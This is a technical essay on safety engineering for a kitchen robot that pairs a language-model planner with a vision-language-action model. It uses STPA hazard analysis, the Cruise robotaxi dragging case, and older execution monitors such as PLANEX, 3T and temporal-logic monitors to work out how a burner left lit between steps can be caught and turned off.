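The researchers then used their table to decide which faults to inject into the robot's software. They simulated 45 scenarios in 2,146 runs. Most of the faults had no visible effect or crashed the system before it could log any effect. The experiment therefore confirmed only some of the predicted scenarios, but it shows how a row in such a table can be turned into a test.

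### From a missing command to a written constraint

The row in which nobody commands BURNER OFF has five parts when written out in full: the planner (source) does not give (type) BURNER OFF (command) after the last pour while the burner is lit (context), leading to H1 and H3 (hazards). To find the causes, the analyst asks of each layer what its process model contains and what feedback would correct that model.

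| Layer | What its process model contains | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The robot is bringing the water, so presumably it has dealt with the hob | Any report about the hob |
| Planner | HEAT and POUR are done; the lighting of the gas may have dropped out of its memory | A current statement that the burner is on |
| Executive | HEAT has ended and only CARRY is running | Any record of effects that outlast a skill |
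| Skill | CARRY's instruction and the latest image, which shows a corridor | Anything about the kitchen |
| Hob | None, since a plain gas knob is not a controller | A sensor on the knob or burner |

The lander had a false process model. In the kitchen, the person's assumption about the hob is false, but the process models of the planner, the executive and the skill can all be true, since HEAT has ended and the corridor is clear. The danger comes from something none of those three models covers, so checking the robot's own records for errors would not reveal it.

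In the second group of causes, the planner does give the command. The skill may turn the wrong knob, or leave the right one at its lowest setting. A small flame may be invisible from the camera's angle, in which case the success detector outputs "yes". This time the planner's process model is wrong, and a better planner would not help.

The obvious constraint is "the planner must command BURNER OFF after the last pour". It covers only the first group of causes. It also sets no time limit, and time matters more than the earlier example of a nearly full pan suggests. If only 100 millilitres remain, a burner delivering one kilowatt to the pan boils it dry in just under four minutes. A constraint that covers both groups might read:

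> While a burner is lit, the robot must stay at the hob and check the burner's state at least every 30 seconds. It must not start CARRY until a reading taken after the BURNER OFF command shows that the burner is off. If no such reading arrives within two minutes of the last pour, it must put down anything hot, stay at the hob and call a person.

A tester can check each sentence against a recording. The constraint applies to the robot as a whole because which layer handles each part is a separate design choice.

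The new rule needs analysing too, because a safeguard can create its own hazard. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its software blocked reverse thrust until switches detected weight on the wheels, to prevent the engines from being reversed in flight. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected reverse thrust and applied high engine power, which pushed the aircraft forwards into an embankment. In the kitchen, steam on the camera could block the reading that CARRY needs, so the constraint requires the robot to put down the cup and call someone rather than wait while holding hot water.

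STPA assumes the worst case throughout and does not estimate how often these events will happen, so the table gives equal weight to a missing BURNER OFF and a cloth on the burner. The builder still needs tests to estimate frequencies, such as running the planner on the same request many times.

### A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian beneath it

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. The car had no language-model planner. It used a learned model to predict how other road users would move and a separate planning system to choose its manoeuvres. The accident is relevant because pulling over, which is normally sensible, became dangerous as a result of what had happened seconds earlier.

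The investigation Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator consists of a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Times are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
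| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses its continuous track of her |
| −0.25 | It commands braking and steering because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
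| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded driving mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent explains that the car's response to a collision depended on the type of object and the side of the impact. The software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. Cruise had designed the pull-over to move a car out of traffic and into what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. According to Koopman, an error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

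Exponent found no hardware or software failure and concluded that it could not assign a single root cause. A failure-by-failure analysis would therefore have had few failures to examine. In STPA's terms, the software gave the command "pull over" when a person under the car made it unsafe. The event also fits the "stop skill" row on duration, because the stop lasted a twentieth of a second. The process model included a side impact but no pedestrian.

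More sensors would not necessarily have corrected it. A side camera captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car slowed in response to wheel slip, but the software treated the slip only as a sign of impaired driving. The available feedback therefore never updated the relevant part of the process model. A camera permanently pointed at the hob could fail in the same way if no software uses its images to detect that a burner is on.

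Koopman argues that a pedestrian being struck nearby and then lost from tracking was reason enough to require approval from remote staff before the car moved again. Those staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company described the defect as a risk that the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", according to a document from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA.

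In the kitchen, too, a robot needs a record of what its last action left behind before it starts a new one. Many robots also have a default fallback, such as lowering the arm or returning to the charging dock, that can be dangerous in some states. A builder should use the table to check each fallback for the case where the gas is on and the gripper holds a full cup.

The comparison has limits. The dragging was not strictly a between-step hazard, because it followed a collision, which would fail any success test. It also took only seconds and involved software that one company controlled, and it doesn't show how often a language model leaves a burner on. Cruise commissioned the investigation, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company in the most favourable light.

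### When the controller is learned

An analyst can usually read a conventional controller's rules and find the variable that holds its process model. A VLA's rules, and whatever it encodes about the kitchen, are spread across the network's weights in a form people can't read, so an analyst may be unable to look up why HEAT left the gas half open.

Part of the answer may lie in training. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often autonomous vehicles. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none looked inside the learned component. Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data, training and evaluation, so writing an incomplete reward function counts as an unsafe control action by the developer. For HEAT, the equivalent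 might be a data collector ending every recording when the water steams. A VLA trained on those recordings has no example of anyone turning off the gas.

Qi and colleagues tried DeepSTPA on an emergency-braking system trained by reinforcement learning and compared the result with an earlier STPA of emergency braking. They rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes and the earlier analysis "partial", but they also rated the time and difficulty "high" for DeepSTPA and "low" for the earlier analysis. Nobody counted the hazards or had an independent team repeat the work. The comparison shows that a larger diagram has more places to look for causes, but not that the extra causes matter in practice. DeepSTPA also analyzes individual network layers, which is of little use to an integrator who has bought a finished VLA and cannot change it.

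RL-STPA replaces inspection with experiment. Senczyszyn and colleagues divide a learned controller's mission into phases, define unsafe control actions for each phase, and then disturb the controller to find out when they occur. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone trained for 20 million steps. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach the other side, with 20 runs in each condition:

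| Wind | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if conditions otherwise resemble those in its training. Twenty runs are too few to support that conclusion, because one failure in 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 22%. The researchers also planned to retrain the drone with more wind and a stricter penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but do not report the results.

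In the runs without wind, the drone reached its target every time but came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres the safety constraint allowed. Similarly, HEAT can pass its test and leave the gas on. Testers therefore need to score safety constraints separately from task success.

For a robot with a planner, RL-STPA has the drawback that it replaces the control structure with a sequence of phases and tests each phase from a prepared starting point, which removes whatever the previous phase would have left behind. The method is still practical for finding out how a skill responds to steam, glare or a stiff knob. The builder should keep the diagram of planner, executive and skills, use RL-STPA's disturbances within each skill, and start some of the trials from the actual end states of the previous skill, for example running POUR with a wet floor or CARRY with the burner on.

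Hobbs and colleagues took a different route and analysed a neural-network autopilot together with a safety filter, a separate controller that can alter the network's commands. The filter applies the permitted command *u* closest to the one the network wanted:

u_applied = argmin ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every safety limit *i*

Here *x* is the state of the aircraft, and each BCᵢ encodes one limit, such as a minimum distance from another aircraft. The filter does not require an understanding of how the network works, which makes the approach attractive for a VLA. However, it can only enforce limits on quantities in *x*. A filter that receives the positions of the arm and nearby people can prevent a collision, but it has no effect on a burner whose state is not in *x*. The paper is an analysis for a planned flight test, so it contains no evidence of how well the filter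 worked.

### What the analysis costs, and how far language models help

STPA tables grow quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, estimate that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions, four for each command. Each of those has four kinds of loss scenario, which makes 320. The hot-water task has six commands (the four skills, BURNER OFF and "stop skill"), so it yields up to 24 unsafe control actions and 96 scenarios. STPA may still cost much less than traditional methods, as Leveson and Thomas write, because those are expensive too.

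That count assumes a fixed set of commands. A planner that writes free-form instructions for a VLA has no fixed set, and nobody can fill in four rows for every possible sentence. The builder can either restrict the planner to a list of approved skills or group commands by what they do, with one set of rows for anything that starts a flow, another for anything that applies heat, and so on. Grouping keeps the work finite, but an instruction that fits no group has not been analysed, so the executive should reject it.

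Language models can draft many of the rows. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft braking system from the handbook, together with lists of losses and hazards. Reviewers rated 39 of the model's 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios (98%) as correct and useful. Two earlier studies with older models had found that about half or less of the output was correct.

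The 98% figure is much weaker evidence than it appears. The hazard list included examples from other systems, such as a satellite being unable to collect scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 were linked to these examples, and the reviewers accepted all 22. The handbook may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Finally, the test didn't measure how many hazards the model missed, which matters more for safety than how many of its suggestions were usable.

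The number of hazards generated is another problem. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model generated 1,159 hazards from 145 losses in a few minutes for under two dollars, then merged them into 50 under human supervision. The researchers found that developers still had to judge which suggestions were relevant and important, so some of the work shifted from writing hazards to sorting the model's output.

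Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe typical errors by language models in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist or writing a constraint too vague to test, like "the system should be safe". Many tools also keep no record of which prompt led to which result. Their own tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Across models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the researchers first compared the output of different models, their software reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names.

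Forcing the model to fill every slot prevents it from skipping a type, but the slots come from a control diagram that the model also generated. If that diagram omits the gas knob, the tool creates no slots for BURNER OFF, and the finished table looks complete without it. The builder should draw or check the diagram while looking at the actual kitchen, before letting a model fill in the rows.

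## How earlier robots monitored execution between plan and control

The constraint on the lit burner applies to the whole robot, so some part of the software has to enforce it while the plan runs. Roboticists have written software for this kind of job since about 1970, when the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was developing Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. The monitors they wrote could detect that a step had failed or that something the plan relied on was no longer true. A burner that stays lit after the water is hot fits neither case, so these monitors don't detect it unless someone writes the condition in by hand.

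### Why robots gained a middle layer

Until the mid-1980s, the usual robot design was sense-plan-act. A sensing system built a model of the world, a planner used the model to produce a plan, and an execution system ran the plan much as a computer runs a program. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this design. The world could change during planning, leaving the plan out of date before execution began. And if one step had an unexpected outcome, the robot carried out the later steps in the wrong situation, and a researcher sometimes had to run after it to press the emergency stop.

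Gat traces both problems to stored state that no longer matches the world. That state includes the world model, the plan and the program counter, which marks the current step. When the counter reaches CARRY, it implies that a cup of hot water is ready, because the planner predicted this. The counter is wrong if POUR missed the cup, and even if POUR succeeded and the counter is right, it contains no information about the gas.

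Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986 went to the other extreme. It linked sensors to motors through simple behaviors that stored as little as possible, because a stored world model can become outdated. But such a robot depends on what its sensors detect at each moment. Gat gives the example of a sonar pulse that glances off a smooth wall and never returns, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot that remembered its recent readings could infer that the wall is still there. A VLA that receives only the current image has the same weakness once the hob is out of view.

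Around 1991, at least three groups independently developed a three-layer design. Gat argues that the layers differ in the kind of state they hold. The cycle times below are for 3T, a version of the design that Bonasso, Firby and colleagues used on several robots and described in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (1997).

| Layer | State it holds | Cycle time in 3T | Nearest part of a current robot |
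|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | None, or state that soon expires | Milliseconds | Skill |
| Sequencer | Memory of the past | Tenths of a second | Executive |
| Deliberator | Predictions of the future | Seconds to tens of seconds | Planner |

The controller must compute each output within a short, fixed time. Any state it stores should expire, so that an outdated value can cause errors only for a limited time. The sequencer chooses which skill runs and with what parameters. It can use the history of the task, but it should not search for plans or predict far ahead, because that takes too long. The deliberator does the slow computation, and the active skill may change several times before the deliberator produces a result.

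Under this division, the sequencer should store the fact that HEAT lit the front burner four minutes ago, because the controller's state would have expired and the deliberator may be busy. In the planner-and-VLA loop that Hu and colleagues describe, the software between the two models does little more than run the stop test, so it does not store this fact.

Gat based the design on experience with working robots, and its layers are not always strictly separated. One of these robots, Alfred, detected collisions from the current in its drive motor. By the time the current rose, the collision had already put the drive mechanism under stress, which would have remained if Alfred had simply stopped. Alfred therefore backed up slowly for a few seconds. Gat would ideally have put this response in the sequencer but put it in the controller for speed. Alfred relieved this small, lingering stress only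 because the programmer knew that stopping would not.

### Detecting failure is not enough

Gat's most influential rule for the controller, cognizant failure, is that a skill must detect when it has failed, even if it could not have prevented the failure. Nobody can build a robot whose skills never fail, but a skill that detects its failures lets the sequencer retry or the planner find another way. HEAT, for example, would have to detect that the gas did not light, that the gripper slipped off the knob or that the pan is not on the burner.

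The rule does not cover the burner that HEAT leaves on, because a between-step hazard arises even though every skill has passed its test. Even if HEAT detects all of its own failures, it has none to report once the water is hot, and neither do POUR and CARRY when they finish.

A robot still needs cognizant failure, the ability to detect when it has failed, because an undetected failure can be dangerous. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only motor commands, so the builder has to add a success detector to catch failures.

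Sequencing languages also differed in how they classified the outcome of a step. Gat's Execution Support Language (ESL) treated one result as normal and every other result as a failure. James Firby's Reactive Action Packages (RAPs) treated all outcomes alike. Bonasso and colleagues prefer the second approach because success and failure become harder to distinguish as tasks become more complex. HEAT supports their view because "water hot, burner lit" is a success that still requires action.

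### PLANEX and SIPE: checking what the plan still needs

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes PLANEX, the program that executed Shakey's plans. The planner, STRIPS, represented each action by its preconditions, the statements it made true and the statements it deleted. PLANEX worked backwards from the goal to find what had to be true before each step. Fikes called this set of statements a kernel. For a plan of *n* steps:

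K₍ₙ₊₁₎ = the statements needed to prove the goal

Kᵢ = the preconditions of step *i*, plus everything in K₍ᵢ₊₁₎ that step *i* does not itself make true

With simple preconditions for the hot-water task, the kernels are:

| Kernel | What must be true | What PLANEX does if this is the highest true kernel |
|---|---|---|
| K₅ | The cup holds hot water and is with the person | Stops, because the task is done |
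| K₄ | The cup holds hot water | Runs CARRY |
| K₃ | The pan holds hot water and the cup is empty | Runs POUR |
| K₂ | The pan holds water and the cup is empty | Runs HEAT |
| K₁ | The pan and the cup are empty | Runs FILL |

Before every step, PLANEX tested the kernels from last to first and ran the step for the first true one it found. If none was true, it called STRIPS for a new plan. It could therefore repeat a step that had failed and skip one that was no longer needed. In Fikes's worked example, the robot finds two boxes already next to each other and skips the step that would push them together.

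PLANEX stored the kernels in a triangle table so that it didn't have to prove the same statement several times. The table has a column for each action and lists the effects that later steps need. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) replaced specific rooms and objects in the table with variables. A robot that found a door locked could then sometimes reuse part of its plan to take a different route.

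HEAT makes "the burner is lit" true, but no later step requires it, so it isn't in any kernel and PLANEX never checks it. Adding BURNER OFF to the plan between POUR and CARRY would not get the burner turned off. After POUR, the cup holds hot water, which is all that CARRY requires. PLANEX tests the kernel for CARRY before the one for BURNER OFF, finds it true and skips BURNER OFF.

To prevent this, the builder has to make "the burner is off" a precondition of CARRY. PLANEX then cannot start CARRY while the burner is lit, and it repeats BURNER OFF if the knob doesn't turn far enough. Putting the condition only in the goal is weaker, because STRIPS could schedule BURNER OFF after CARRY and leave the flame unattended. Similarly, any executive that skips steps to save time must not skip a clean-up step just because the task can continue without it.

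Repeating a step can also be dangerous. Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, notes that PLANEX can loop forever if an action never produces the effect in its description. If HEAT keeps failing to light the burner, every attempt may release more unburned gas, so the executive needs a limit on retries and a step that closes the valve after each failed attempt.

SRI's later planning system, SIPE, also recorded why each condition mattered. *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985) describes links in the plan that specify how long each achieved condition must remain true. When an unexpected change occurred, SIPE added an event called "Mother Nature" to the plan to represent it, deduced what else had changed, and checked which remaining steps were affected. An earlier report, *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984), lists six replanning actions SIPE could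 use to repair a plan, such as retrying a step, inserting a new one, or choosing a different object.

If a person turns off the gas while the water is still cold, SIPE can infer that POUR needs hot water and add a goal to heat it again. But if the burner is still lit after POUR, SIPE detects no problem, because the link for "the burner is lit" only specifies how long the burner must stay lit, and that period has ended. To deal with this hazard, the plan would need a second kind of link that sets a deadline for turning the burner off.

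SIPE also relied on a human user to type in what had changed. It assumed that these facts were correct and that nothing had gone wrong beyond what it could deduce from them. Wilkins acknowledges that this avoids some of the hardest problems in controlling a mobile robot, including turning camera images into statements such as "the burner is lit".

### Sequencers that could clean up

Firby's RAPs moved more of the work from the planner to the sequencer. Each package describes a routine task, with a test for success and one or more methods suited to different circumstances. In an example from Bonasso and colleagues, a robot attaches itself to a spacecraft magnetically if the hull contains iron and grips it otherwise. A simplified package for HEAT might be:

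```
task: heat-water(pan)
succeed when: hot(pan)
method, if the hob is gas:
    place pan on front burner
    light front burner
    wait for hot(pan)
```

Like the other success tests for HEAT, this one ends the task while the gas is still on. A package for the whole hot-water task could test for both "cup delivered" and "burner off", but its author would have to think of the second condition.

RAPs also gave the sequencer a memory that outlasted individual skills. Chip, a trash-collecting robot at the University of Chicago, used RAPs and a module that stored the locations of trash the robot had seen but not yet picked up. Chip collected hundreds of pieces over many trials and could run for several hours. A sequencer could keep a similar list of burners lit but not yet turned off, although it would also need to know which entries are urgent.

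In 3T, a skill manager beneath the RAPs sequencer gave every skill the same software interface. The interface specified the skill's inputs and outputs, its computation, a start-up routine, and functions to enable and disable it. The disable function did any clean-up when the sequencer no longer needed the skill. Special skills called events ran alongside the others and notified the sequencer when they detected a particular condition.

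Of these mechanisms, the disable function comes closest to solving the burner problem. 3T could run several skills at once, so HEAT could stay enabled during POUR and turn off the gas when the sequencer disabled HEAT. In Hu and colleagues' loop, only one instruction is active at a time, so HEAT has already ended when POUR begins. Even in 3T, turning off a manual knob would require a free gripper, so the sequencer could not disable HEAT while the only arm was holding the pan. The interface also lets the programmer define "clean-up", and the programmer might only stop a camera process and leave the flame on.

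ESL programs had an explicit way to guarantee clean-up. Gat built ESL as an extension of Lisp, so its programs could use Common Lisp's `unwind-protect`, which runs a clean-up command when a block of code ends, whether normally or because of an error. For the hot-water task, the code could be:

```
(unwind-protect
    (progn (heat pan)
           (pour pan cup))
  (burner-off))
(carry cup)
```

Because the block contains HEAT and POUR, the robot runs BURNER OFF before it leaves, even if POUR reports a failure. BURNER OFF may then have to begin by putting down the pan. If the block contained only HEAT, the program would turn off the gas as soon as HEAT returned, which is too early if the cup is not ready. If it contained CARRY as well as HEAT and POUR, the gas would stay on until the robot had delivered the water.

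This mechanism guarantees only that the program calls BURNER OFF. It does not check that the flame is out, and it cannot run if the computer loses power. It is still useful, but the robot also needs a separate reading of the burner and a safe response to a software crash.

ESL also became the basis for the executive in NASA's Remote Agent, which was designed to control an uncrewed spacecraft. *Abstract resource management in an unconstrained plan execution system* (Gat and Pell, 1998) describes how the executive had to manage the spacecraft's configuration while a plan was running. Lighting a burner likewise changes the kitchen's configuration for later steps.

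Another approach is to monitor execution without trying to predict every hazard. In *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans*, Fernandez and Simmons (1998) arranged a mobile robot's monitors in layers, from general ones that covered many unexpected situations to specific ones that detected particular problems quickly. In a kitchen, a general monitor could look for any unexpected source of heat, while a specific one checked the front burner. The general monitor might catch a burner missing from the plan, but it would also have to distinguish that burner from one a person is using to cook.

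### A monitor that spans several actions

Many later systems compared the state the planner had predicted with the state the sensors detected. Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) point out in *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* that many differences between the two are harmless. The comparison would also miss the hazard of the lit burner, because an accurate description of HEAT predicts that the burner will be lit afterwards, which matches the sensor reading.

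Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, at Linköping University in Sweden, wrote conditions on how the world may change over time and used them on a 3.6-metre-long uncrewed Yamaha helicopter. Its planned tasks included delivering medical supplies after a disaster. Their full account, *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (2009), gives an example in which the helicopter picks up a box with an electromagnet. The box must stay attached through several later actions, until the helicopter deliberately releases it.

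Their first version of the monitor used altitude to infer which action was in progress. Once the helicopter was above 7 metres with a box, the box had to stay attached until the helicopter was below 4 metres. This missed any box that fell before the helicopter reached 7 metres, and the monitor also stopped checking if the helicopter descended for some other reason. The improved version used execution flags, which are true while a particular action is running:

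```
executing-attach-box  U[0,5000]
    ( attached  U  executing-detach-box )
```

*A* U *B* means that *A* must remain true until *B* becomes true, and the numbers give a time window in milliseconds. The box must become attached within five seconds, while the attach action is running, and then stay attached until the detach action begins. The sequencer starts this monitor with the attach action, but the monitor keeps running after that action ends.

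For the burner, the condition that must persist is the robot's presence at the hob. Allowing HEAT one minute to place the pan and light the gas gives:

```
executing-HEAT  U[0,60000]
    ( burner-lit  AND  ( robot-at-hob  U  burner-off ) )
```

The burner must light within a minute, while HEAT is running, and the robot must then stay at the hob until the burner is off. The term `burner-lit` is essential because the burner is also off before HEAT lights it. Without this term, the first reading would satisfy the formula and the monitor would stop before the gas was on.

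The software checks such a formula by progression. After each new reading, it replaces the formula with whatever the remaining readings must satisfy. If the result is "false", no future event can satisfy the condition, and the monitor reports a violation immediately. For a robot that leaves with the gas on, the sequence might be:

| Time since HEAT began | Reading | What the formula still requires |
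|---|---|---|
| 0 | HEAT is running and the burner is off | The burner lights within a minute, and the robot then stays until it is off |
| 2 minutes | HEAT is running, the burner is lit and the robot is at the hob | The robot stays at the hob until the burner is off |
| 6 minutes | POUR is running, the burner is lit and the robot is at the hob | The same |
| 7 minutes | CARRY is running, the burner is lit and the robot is at the kitchen door | Nothing can satisfy it: violation |

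When the monitor reports the violation, every skill has succeeded or is still running normally, but the robot has already left the hob. To stop it from leaving, the builder also needs a precondition monitor that checks for `burner-off` before CARRY starts.

The first formula sets no deadline, so a robot could wait beside the flame until the pan boiled dry. A second formula, which starts with the last POUR, adds the two-minute limit from the earlier constraint:

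```
executing-POUR  U
    ( NOT executing-POUR  AND  EVENTUALLY[0,120000] burner-off )
```

A single false "off" reading from the sensor would also satisfy both formulas and end the monitoring. The Linköping team had a similar problem when the magnet touched the box briefly without holding it, so they required the box to remain attached for at least a second. Here, the builder could replace `burner-off` with a requirement that the burner read "off" continuously for three seconds.

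Checking the formulas takes little computing power. On the helicopter's 1.4 GHz processor, the software could check about 2,500 formulas of one common type every tenth of a second, even with the worst-case sequence of readings. Doherty and colleagues expected any bottleneck to come from collecting and processing sensor data. Sensing is also likely to be the bottleneck in monitoring a gas burner that has no sensor.

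The researchers tested the system in flight and in simulation, but the delivery mission ran only in simulation, with the real flight software, because the winch and magnet were still under development in 2008. When a monitor reported a violation, the helicopter cancelled its plan and hovered. It could then run a recovery action specific to that monitor before replanning. A violation of the burner formula would also need a specific recovery action, because stopping in the doorway would leave the gas on.

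The Linköping software could also generate some monitors automatically. If one action produced an effect that a later action needed, the software created a formula requiring the effect to last until then. It generated the box monitor this way, because the detach action requires an attached box. It would not generate a monitor for turning off the burner unless a later action had `burner-off` as a precondition. Like PLANEX and SIPE, it based these monitors on what the plan needed.

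### Costs, and what the current loop leaves out

These systems depended on people describing each action and deciding what to monitor. Shakey's test environment had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes, and took about 160 logical statements to describe. Two of its developers, Fikes and Nilsson (1993), later called the robot, its environment and its tasks "quite simple by today's standards". Alfred was the only robot to complete the coffee-delivery event at a 1993 contest, but it could not detect a coffeepot, so a person had to tell it when one was nearby.

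Even with a detailed model, someone had to select the conditions to check. Doherty and colleagues let designers mark these individually, because some discrepancies do not matter and some readings take substantial resources to obtain. Their helicopter usually needed only a few formulas at once and never more than a few dozen. A household robot may need many more, because a kitchen contains more kinds of appliances, containers and food than the delivery mission had objects. *Portable High-level Agent Programming with golog++*, by Mataré, Viehmann and colleagues (2021), reduces part of the work by separating the task description from the details of a particular robot. Builders still have to write both, but they can reuse the task description on different hardware.

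Learned skills removed much of the programming that made the old robots narrow. A VLA can attempt a new instruction without a hand-written routine, but it also comes without the list of effects that PLANEX and the Linköping monitors relied on. The loop around it often omits several functions of the middle layer as well:

| Function | Earlier example | Basic planner-and-VLA loop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record after a skill ends | RAPs memory | A few recent steps in the planner's prompt |
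| Check conditions before a skill starts | PLANEX kernels | No separate check |
| Watch for other events while a skill runs | 3T event skills | Only the stop test for the current instruction |
| Follow a condition through several steps | Linköping formulas | Only if the planner notices and remembers it |
| Clean up when a skill ends or fails | 3T disable function | Only if the planner issues another instruction |

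A builder can restore all five functions by adding a layer between the planner and the VLA, without replacing either. Many robots now use behavior trees for this layer. To turn off the gas, the layer would also need a reading of the burner and a rule that makes a lit, unattended burner a violation.

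## Choosing which layer owns each lingering effect

Even after adding a layer between the planner and the VLA, a builder still has to decide which part of the robot must get the gas turned off. The builder can do this with a clean-up duty, a recorded obligation to end a lingering effect or make it safe, with a named owner and a deadline. The owner is the layer that must make sure this happens, though another layer may do the physical work. For example, the executive can own the duty for the burner and start a BURNER OFF skill to turn the knob.

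The owner could be any of four parts of the system:

| Owner | What happens to the burner after the last pour |
|---|---|
| Skill | The skill turns off the gas before it returns, without a separate instruction |
| Planner | The planner issues BURNER OFF as a step of its own |
| Executive | The executive keeps an entry for the lit burner and does not start CARRY until a reading shows that the burner is off |
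| Independent monitor | A device with its own sensor cuts the gas at a fixed limit of time or temperature |

### The skill cleans up after itself

Having a skill undo its own effect works well when nothing needs that effect after the skill ends. Only FILL uses running water, so it can close the tap while the gripper is still beside the handle. The builder adds "the tap is closed" to FILL's success test, and no other layer has to track whether the tap is open.

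HEAT is harder because the flame may need to stay on for the next step, for example if the person asked for two cups. The VLA's instruction and current image usually don't indicate this. The planner could add "then turn off the burner" to the instruction, but then the planner has made the decision and HEAT only carries it out.

A skill that owned the burner would also have to stay still when no action is needed. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLAs can do this in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They ran six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, including opening a drawer and turning on the stove. They changed only the instruction between conditions, keeping the same 200 starting scenes and random seeds. A robot counted as holding still if it completed no task, touched nothing and moved its arm less than 5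 cm.

With an empty instruction, none of the six models kept the robot still in any episode. Five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. For one version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, turning on the stove was one of the two tasks completed most often.

The researchers also gave two GR00T checkpoints impossible instructions, such as "paint the cabinet red". The robots moved in all 400 episodes, and they completed some other task in 61% of episodes with one checkpoint and 73% with the other. Yet when the instruction named a feasible task other than the one the scene was set up for, the same checkpoints completed the named task in 92% and 96% of episodes. Jang and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects the task but does not control whether the robot starts. They point to the training data, in which every recording shows a robot carrying out an instruction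 and none shows one waiting.

They tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction | No checkpoint held still | Three checkpoints completed more unrequested tasks than before |
| Holding the arm if the first planned movements nearly match those for an empty instruction | Worked for five of the six checkpoints | For the sixth, π0.5, it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of nonsense ones |
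| Fine-tuning GR00T on examples of holding still | No completed tasks in 1,800 episodes with empty, vague or nonsense instructions | The robot still completed a task in 66–70% of episodes when the instruction named an absent object |

The study covers one simulated kitchen layout and did not test clean-up. Still, an order to turn off a burner that is already off resembles the study's impossible instructions, and a VLA may well turn the knob anyway and open the gas. The high success rates on feasible instructions suggest letting the VLA carry out BURNER OFF after another layer has checked that the burner is on.

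Training a skill on safe behavior reduces safety violations, but so far not by enough. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software system built around an unmodified VLA. It also reports tests of a model fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations, which violated safety constraints in 52.6% of 900 episodes, compared with 71.1% for the original model.

### The planner schedules the clean-up

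The planner receives the person's request, so it can best judge whether anyone still needs the flame. Some planners also reliably turn off a stove when told in the prompt that it is on. But to be responsible for turning off the stove, the planner must have the right information, keep track of the task and respond in time.

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such decisions in a simulated house with a robot and networked appliances. In its tasks, the same smoke alarm can come from a pan of oil about to ignite, a pan on fire, a resident cooking or a faulty sensor. The robot must switch off the stove in the first two cases and leave it on for the resident. OpenAI's Astra, the best of six models, switched it off within about half a second of simulated time in both the fire and the resident cases, before taking an image. It identified the resident about 15 seconds later. Across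 all six models, 42 of the 122 failed episodes involved a forbidden intervention and 16 involved a missed intervention.

The opposite mistake was common when there was no alarm. The researchers expected the robot to lock the house after the resident left, but no model did. A burner left on after a successful pour raises no alarm either.

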